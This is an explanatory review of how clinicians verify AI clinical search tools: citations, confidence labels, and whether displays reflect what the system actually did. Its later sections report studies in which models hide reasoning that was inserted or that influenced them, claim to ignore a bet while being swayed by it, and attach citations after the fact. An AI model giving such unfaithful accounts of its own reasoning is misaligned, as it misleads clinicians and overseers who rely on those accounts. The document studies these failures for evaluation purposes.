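When sources were available, participants opened at least one 26% of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no sources to open. On these figures, slightly more than half of the benefit of sources came from cases where people opened one. However, people who open sources may be more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Even they answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time when Theta was wrong, which is worse than guessing between two options.

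The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. That conflict can disappear when an AI system misreads the question, because the sources then support its answer to the wrong question.

Sources can expose a false assumption about a matter of fact, but they can't show which patient a doctor had in mind. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first but corrected it after checking the sources.

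Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the whole continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap. Still, the drop is more than twice as large as the one from adding sources, and participants could notice a contradiction without opening a link.

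### Trust in useless references

If people open few references, a list may reassure them even when the documents are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed their own questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got web pages found by searching for the answer, while others got pages from earlier participants' questions, so someone who asked about the moon might see a link about taxes.

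Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, though less than relevant citations did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who had seen no citations (7.55 against 7.73), so checking seems to have removed the extra trust. But participants checked only 193 of the answers with citations, and people who check may be more suspicious from the start.

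Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that invalid references increased trust as much as valid ones. Their 4,927 participants were representative of American adults and saw answers to nine fixed questions from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Some references were accurate, and others were broken, invalid or invented. Perhaps participants in Ding's experiment penalised bad references because many of the random web addresses were obviously irrelevant.

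Both experiments measured trust, so neither shows that bad references make people accept wrong answers. The effect on trust may also be weaker in medicine. When Li and Aral analyzed topics separately, references did not significantly increase trust in answers about vaccines or universal healthcare. Each of these results is based on less data than the overall finding, though, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

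Evidence about doctors is more limited. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who judged that a citation supported the AI's answer were more likely to defer to it. Deferring is sensible if that judgement is correct. The analysis of when physicians resisted the AI covers only 48 decisions. The investigators also did not vary the citations experimentally, so physicians who already liked the answer may have judged its source more generously.

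### How often people open the sources

The lowest rate of citation checking comes from Ding's study, in which participants asked their own questions. They checked citations for 9.8% of the answers that had any, and 58% of participants never checked one. The 9.8% figure overstates how much they read, because Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which revealed only the web address. In Kim's experiment, where the questions were deliberately hard and participants could not search elsewhere, 189 of the 308 never opened a source.

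A click is also weak evidence that someone checked a source carefully. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search results clicked on them more often but spent less time evaluating them.

The figures for clinicians are much higher, but they come from surveys rather than records of what people opened, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of the medical students and residents who used generative AI said they compared its output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always. Healthcare professionals surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking an average of 70% of their AI-drafted letters and discharge summaries line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less thoroughly. A doctor can check a discharge summary against what she knows about her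 patient, but to check a citation she has to read a paper she may never have seen.

Doctors sometimes judge sources they can't see. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, and three general-purpose models. Two-thirds of them were assigned to see the text without its citations. In that group, OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, where physicians preferred its answers 38.8 percentage points more often than the competing ones. They may have judged by the studies and guidelines named in the text, or by its general tone.

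Physicians in the study also barely agreed on which answers were easier to verify. Their agreement was 9%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The median comparison took 127 seconds, during which a physician had to read two answers and rate them on five qualities, so few physicians could have opened many papers. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys. The study measured which answers physicians preferred, but not whether they checked them.

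### How often citations support the claims

Early language models often invented references. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes a test of a hospital-style chat tool that used GPT-4 to answer clinicians' questions. Of 162 references checked in its answers, only 60 could be confirmed to exist. A clinician can catch an invented reference by searching for its title, even without knowing the subject.

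References to real but irrelevant papers are harder to catch. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim about rare diseases. It produced 577 different numbers, of which 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A clinician who checked that the number existed would find a real paper, and would have to read at least the title to see that it was about something else. The model was citing from memory, so these rates don't apply to tools that search for documents before they answer.

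AI Overviews search before answering, but their citations often fail to support the text. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable cited statements (95% confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

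The estimate depends on an automated checker that was stricter than the human coders. The investigators corrected for this using a sample of 100 statements, which is why the margin of error is so wide. AI Overviews are also a consumer product, so a clinical tool with a curated collection might do much better.

Agnoli and colleagues used another AI model to grade the overviews' accuracy against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between these scores and the share of statements supported by their sources. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Noise may be part of the reason, since both measures were automated and each overview had only three or four statements that the checker could assess. But 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which a reader can't discover by checking whether each sentence matches its source.

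Developers can make the comparison quicker by putting a quotation from the source next to each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models follow an instruction to quote word for word in clinical answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 100%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 69%. An exact quotation saves the clinician from searching through a paper, but it may not support the claim, and it can leave out which patients were studied. The doctor with the dialysis patient would not learn from an accurate quotation that a drug "reduced the risk of stroke" that the trial had excluded such patients.

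### Reasons for keeping and dropping documents

Even a reader who opens every page in a source list can't tell what the tool left out or why. In Agnoli's study, overviews with citations cited 8.5 sources on average, but only 44.4% of the top five results from Google's ordinary search were among the cited pages. Compared with those results, the overviews relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government services and academic health systems.

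Explaining why the tool chose its sources could fill that gap, and the reasons for dropping documents are probably the most useful for catching misreadings. If the tool says it kept three trials because they are "relevant to stroke prevention", the clinician learns little, but its reason for dropping the dialysis study would alert her at once. A complete list of dropped documents would be far too long, though. For the Aquablation question, AskTrip scored 137 of 202 documents below its usual relevance threshold. A tool might show only the few documents that came closest to being included, with a short reason for each.

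One part of Li and Aral's experiment comes closest to testing such explanations. Some participants saw Google's own description of how AI search works, including its advantages, its drawbacks and the claim that it used "high quality web results". On average, this had no effect on trust or on willingness to share the answer, but it made people with less education and people who had never used generative AI more willing to share it. The text was the same for every question and didn't explain why any particular document was chosen, so readers could not have used it to find an error.

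None of the experiments described here varied the reasons for choosing sources. A direct test would use answers in which the tool had dropped a good study for a wrong reason. Some participants would see the reason and others only the source list, and the investigators would count how many in each group noticed the mistake. The test should include both reasons that conflict with the question and reasons that are scientifically poor, because clinicians will probably be better at spotting the first kind.

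### A green box beside a cautious answer

A confidence label is quicker to read than a source list, but the reader has to know what it rates. Trip Database describes a clinician who asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The summary described the treatment as investigational and the evidence as limited and indirect, particularly for the shoulder, but beside it was a green box with the word "Good".

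The clinician and a medical student were comparing AskTrip with another evidence tool. At first they took the green box to mean that AskTrip was more supportive of radiation. They took a little while to realise that "Good" referred to confidence in the cautious answer.

The summary and the box were consistent, since a tool can report high confidence that the evidence is weak. But the label combined ratings of the evidence and the answer. Before June 2026, AskTrip's score reflected only the quality of the evidence it used. Trip Database then added how well the tool had answered the question, because an answer could draw on guidelines and systematic reviews and still be poor. A careful answer based on weak studies could now earn a "Good", and a clinician could not tell from the label whether the evidence or the answer was good.

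Just over a week after describing the problem, Trip removed the colours and split the score into two ratings. One covers the strength and relevance of the evidence, and the other covers how well the answer addresses the question and reflects that evidence. For the radiation question, a low rating for the evidence and a high rating for the answer would make sense to most clinicians. Trip acted on feedback from two people and does not report testing the new design, but the change addresses the confusion they described.

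Colour can also affect trust in ways that designers don't intend. Li and Aral highlighted text in AI answers in green where the model was more certain and orange where it was less certain. Compared with no highlighting, orange alone lowered trust the most, but a mixture of green and orange lowered it too. Participants apparently did not use the colours to decide which parts to believe. AskTrip's green box seems to have had the opposite effect, which suggests that context matters as much as colour.

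### "Limited evidence" about sexual and reproductive rights

A label can err on the side of caution, as AskTrip's answers to the three questions on sexual and reproductive rights show. The questions arrived within 15 minutes of one another, and Trip assumes one person asked all three. The first answer, described earlier, mostly covered access to health services rather than legal rights.

The second question was how sexual rights differ from reproductive rights. AskTrip began with a helpful distinction, but then criticised its sources for lacking "exhaustive empirical validation of the distinctions". That criticism would be fair for a claim that a drug works, but no trial could validate a definition, which needs clear wording, a named source and an account of who disagrees with it. AskTrip had also searched outside Trip's collection and found a World Health Organization (WHO) source, but it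 applied the same unsuitable standard to it.

The third question was how the literature defines sexual rights. AskTrip gathered themes from studies of various populations and noted that the literature relies heavily on international conventions and human rights frameworks. Trip points out that those frameworks could be central to a good answer. The WHO's working definition is based on existing human rights, so AskTrip could have started with that definition and compared it with others.

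Trip concludes that "limited evidence" can mean that nobody has done the research, that the database doesn't hold it, or that the search missed it. If the research doesn't exist, a clinician has to rely on judgement. If the database lacks it, she can look elsewhere, and if the search missed it, she can reword the question. The answers about rights add a fourth possibility, that the tool applied the wrong standard to good sources. Trip suggests that it is sometimes more accurate to say that the sources found "do not adequately answer this question".

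The second answer can also be seen as a misreading of the type of question. The user wanted a concept explained, but AskTrip assessed the material as though she had asked for proof. If it had shown "You want to know what research has established about the difference", she might have objected. The phrase "limited evidence" did not give her that chance, because it sounds like a fact about the research.

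### How a label can hide a misreading

A confidence label misleads if it rates the evidence for a different question from the one the user asked. For the dialysis patient, the tool has three large trials that agree, and its answer reports them accurately. If the tool scores itself against its own reading of the question, both of AskTrip's new ratings could be high. Splitting the score would then not help the user, because both ratings would be reassuring.

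AskTrip's ratings cover relevance to the question, so they could catch a misreading if the tool scored its answer against the user's original words. Trip does not explain which version of the question it uses for these ratings or for the relevance scores. AskTrip rated its answer to the Aquablation question 3 out of 3 for both evidence base and answer quality, even though it had filed the question under "Outlook & Future Care". The scores can't show whether the odd category did no harm or the ratings failed to detect a problem it caused.

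Figures from AskTrip's first 20,000 questions also raise doubts about whether its labels reflect how well the evidence fits the question. Trip classed 2,433 of the questions as mainly about matters such as staffing, ethics and policy, which its collection covers less well than treatments. AskTrip labelled 49.7% of its answers to these questions "High" or "Good", the same share as for all 20,000. Trip warns that this doesn't mean the answers were equally accurate, because it did not analyse the answers. Most of the labels also probably date from before June 2026, and until then the score didn't reflect how well the tool had answered the question.

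A low confidence rating can also hide a misreading of the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the tool narrows the question to the first twelve weeks. It finds two small studies and labels the evidence "limited". The doctor may conclude that nobody knows whether the drug is safe and withhold a useful treatment, although large studies have included women who, like her patient, were later in pregnancy. Because the label sounds cautious, she has little reason to suspect an error.

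Developers could reduce this problem by stating in the label what it rates. "Limited evidence on use in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy" would show the doctor the rating and how the tool had read the question. "Limited evidence that radiation relieves shoulder osteoarthritis" would also have been hard to mistake for a recommendation. For the patient on dialysis, the tool would have to take the label's wording from the trials' entry criteria, as with the reworded dose suggested earlier. If it used its faulty reading instead, the label would be "Strong evidence in adults with atrial fibrillation", and the clinician would again have to notice that dialysis was missing.

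## Whether the display reports what the system did

A tool can include "dialysis" in its restatement of a question but drop the word from its searches. The clinician would see that the restatement matches what she meant and trust an answer about other patients. Her check works only if the display is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and its validity as separate things to evaluate. Every step of an explanation can be medically true even if none of them influenced the answer.

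### Three origins of a display

A display's faithfulness depends largely on where its text comes from. The table uses invented examples for the dialysis question.

| Origin | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a value the software used | Search sent: "anticoagulants AND atrial fibrillation AND dialysis" | The value is accurate but had little effect on the answer |
| Summary of the model's intermediate text | "Checked whether the trials enrolled dialysis patients" | The summary differs from the text, or the text omits what influenced the answer |
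| Account written after the answer | "I left out that trial because it was small" | The model gives a plausible reason that played no part |

Software can copy a search string directly from the request it sent, so the screen shows the string the tool used. A model's description of its search is less reliable. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) cites earlier work on two search agents, models that issue searches as they reason, whose reasoning did not always match their searches. Developers should therefore show the search string itself, although users may need help to read it.

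Users usually can't tell these origins apart on the screen. A page like AskTrip's can show a document count beside a question category. Software can produce the count by counting documents, but the category is probably a model's judgement that the software stored.

### A recorded category with little effect

Suppose the tool stores and displays "Population: patients on dialysis". The record is accurate, but the model that writes the answer may also receive the clinician's original question and documents about other patients. It could write the whole answer from those without using the stored population.

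*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem in a model's reasoning. If the reasoning is faithful, the question influences the answer through the reasoning. If the model can also go directly from the question to the answer, the reasoning may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

Clinical search tools can have such shortcuts by design. For example, one of AskTrip's searches uses the clinician's own words. That search protects her if the system picks the wrong category, but it also means she can infer less about the answer from a correct category, and correcting a wrong one may change very little.

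### Text inserted into the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning to test whether the reasoning affects their answers at all. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists.

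The investigators then started the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, and the model continued as though it had written the instruction itself. Some instructions gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans. Others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. When the model left the item off its list, the investigators asked it why.

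| Model | Fall in how often the item appeared, extreme reason | Fall, plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 points | 56.1 points | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 points | 92.7 points | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 points | 85.7 points | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Hao and colleagues describe the falls as 73 to 92 points across models and types of reason, but that range fits only the extreme reasons. DeepSeek-R1's fall was less than 73 points with the plausible reasons.

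The falls support the case for reasoning displays, because they show that the reasoning can determine the answer. But the inserted sentence was a direct order to exclude something, and an ordinary step, such as "metformin reduces the absorption of B12", may affect the answer much less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, and other research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it for the task. A tool that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function probably needs its steps more than one that recalls a standard dose.

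The models' answers to the follow-up question were much less reliable. In one example, the model claimed it had left Einstein out because he overshadows other scientists. Hao and colleagues counted an admission only if the model restated the inserted reason and presented it as its own, so a looser standard would give higher rates. Some of the rare admissions referred to the private reasoning, so the models apparently still had access to it at least sometimes.

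A clinician who asks a tool "Why did you leave out the dialysis trial?" also gets an explanation written after the answer. The experiment used subjective lists, so its rates may not apply to her question. She would still do better to check the search terms and the recorded reason for dropping the trial.

### Influences that the reasoning omits

Hao and colleagues put the cause of the answer into the reasoning, while other investigators put it into the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

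*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran such a test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young repeated the test with 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% this time, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses with a different method raised the average to 82.6%. The results vary too much for any of these figures to be a reliable estimate for a clinical tool.

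How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. When Young told them that they had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged this influence only 35.5% of the time. In a clinical tool, a wrong answer early in a conversation could similarly affect later answers without this being visible in the reasoning.

Users may not see everything that the reasoning mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 responses that had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. This share may be too high, because some of the words Young searched for, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can occur by chance in a long text. Still, a tool that displays only the justification in its answer probably hides some influences that its reasoning would reveal.

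Search tools have a further problem because much of what they read comes from documents rather than the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views or level of expertise. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. When answers followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer if the information came from the tool. The gap appeared in all 15 models and ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

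These were preferences rather than medical facts, and the investigators wrote the tool request themselves. But a clinical tool might well retrieve a profile describing its user as a cardiologist. If it then read her question about a child as one about adult heart disease, the profile might not appear in its reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, and newer models often ignore them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

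In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by changing a detail that should not affect the answer. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that an estimate above a threshold will send money to a good cause and one below it will send money to a bad cause. Other runs swap the two causes.

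The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates on that side, the bias is:

2 × (p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, or about 58% of estimates. Gemini's reasoning often included statements that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude's often included claims that it was ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, partly because they developed most of the tasks on Claude.

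They also compared Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with the summaries that users see. The full reasoning almost never mentioned the threshold's influence. The summaries sometimes did, and they sometimes left out claims to be honest, so they looked more faithful than the reasoning itself. In the hiring experiment described earlier, the rewritten reasoning left out the AI's doubts. A user who sees only a summary can't tell whether it makes the original reasoning look better or worse.

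### Citations added afterwards

Readers may also take a citation to mean that the tool got a statement from the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a citation can be correct but unfaithful. For example, a model may give a dose it learned in training and then cite a guideline that happens to confirm the dose but was not its source.

Khan and Bhuyan used Wallat and colleagues' method to measure how easily such citations move from one document to another. A model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again.

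One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The investigators then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, citations moved in 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of cases, about one in eight overall. On questions based on other web pages, they moved in 2.9%. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

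Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. This slightly overstates the result, because the added words gave the model some reason to cite the altered passage. The test shows how easily matching words can attract a citation, which isn't quite the same as how often models attach citations afterwards in normal use. The model also had only 7 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model might do better.

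A clinician can use a correct citation to verify a dose even if the model didn't get the dose from that source. But if the model recalled an outdated dose from its training and then searched for a document to match, it might cite an old guideline and omit a newer one that gives a different dose. The reference list would then wrongly suggest that the model had weighed the evidence before choosing a dose.

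### Two explanations of one alert

Explanations of numerical predictions have a similar weakness. Many clinical models give a prediction without an explanation, so developers apply a separate method to estimate which factors contributed most to it. Different methods can identify different factors for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care explanations of an AI tool's alerts, produced by two methods. The tool warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For one patient, the main factor from the first method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the factors from the second method did. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked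 it differently.

The clinicians weren't very concerned, provided the alert itself was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway. This makes sense for an alert, because a nurse at the bedside can measure the patient's breathing and blood pressure regardless of the explanation. However, every prediction in the study was correct, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

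Twelve of the 14 also linked trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred the second method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Her preference isn't evidence that the explanation was faithful, because an explanation can match what a doctor expects without showing what the model used.

### Changing one element

A hospital considering a tool can test whether a displayed element affects the answer by changing it and running the question again. It should choose an element that ought to change the answer. Suppose the question is "Is aspirin suitable for fever?" and the tool displays "Population: adults (implied)". Changing the population to children should change the answer, because in children aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness that affects the brain and liver.

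The tester has to change the stored population without changing the question. If she types "children" into the question instead, the display and the answer may both change because both depend on her words, even if the displayed population has no effect on the answer. She can change the stored population herself if the tool lets her edit its restatement of the question. Otherwise the developer has to do it.

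| Searches after the change | Answer after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cover children | Warns against aspirin | The population affects both the search and the answer |
| Cover children | Still recommends aspirin | The tool searched correctly but ignored what it found |
| Still cover adults | Warns against aspirin | The population affects only the writing, so the sources may not fit |
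| Still cover adults | Still recommends aspirin | The displayed population has little effect |

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester also needs repeated runs without the change. The effect of the change is:

share of changed runs with the expected answer − share of unchanged runs with that answer

If the tool warns about children in 18 of 20 changed runs and 3 of 20 unchanged ones, the effect is 75 percentage points (90% − 15%). If it warns about children in 18 of 20 runs either way, the change had no effect, perhaps because the tool almost always includes the warning.

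Khan and Bhuyan show that the changed runs can be misleading without the original runs for comparison. In one version of their test, they added words to a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model had cited the passage every time before the change and cited it in 79% to 90% of cases afterward, so the added words had, if anything, made citations less common. Without the earlier figure, 79% to 90% would look like a very strong effect.

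The tester should also make changes that ought not to affect the answer, as Betley and colleagues did with the bet. For example, she could mention that her hospital already uses a certain drug. If the tool then rates the drug more favourably and the display doesn't show why, the display has left out something that influenced the answer.

One question is too few to judge a tool. Even if the answer changed correctly for all 30 questions in a test, the true failure rate could be almost 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The questions should also include rare populations and awkward wording, because a tool may handle questions about children correctly but drop the phrase "on dialysis". None of the experiments described here ran this test on a clinical search tool.

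### When an unfaithful account still helps

The research organisation METR has argued that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young cites this argument in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* and considers his own results consistent with it.

An explanation that makes a medical claim can help a clinician check an answer even if it doesn't report how the model reached that answer. If a tool explains that metformin reduces the absorption of B12, she can look this up, and the claim is true whether or not the model used it. She can also check a dose against the cited guideline even if the model found the guideline after producing the answer. A false medical claim in the explanation can also warn her about the answer, if she knows enough to notice it.

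A clinician can't use a textbook to check how an AI tool read her question. Suppose the tool displays, "I've read your question as: do blood thinners prevent strokes in patients on dialysis?" She knows what she meant, so she can tell whether the restatement is right, but not whether the tool acted on it. To find out, she has to look at the search terms, the patients in the cited trials or the population named in the answer.

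Unfaithful restatements also limit how many misreadings a careful reader can catch. In the earlier invented example, a tool misread 80 of 1,000 questions, and clinicians wrongly objected to 5% of correct restatements. Suppose that for 20 of the 80, the restatement looked right but the tool answered a different question. Even if clinicians noticed every wrong restatement, they would catch only the other 60, plus about one of the 20 by a mistaken objection. When a clinician didn't object, the chance of a misreading would still be about 2%, compared with zero if every restatement were faithful.

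Developers can remove part of this risk by making the tool act on what it displays. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into computer code and the software runs the code to get the answer. The code accurately shows how the software reached the answer, though the translation can still be wrong. A clinical tool could similarly search only with the restatement the clinician has approved. Her approval would have more influence on the results, but without a search using her original words, any omission she overlooked in the restatement would affect every search.
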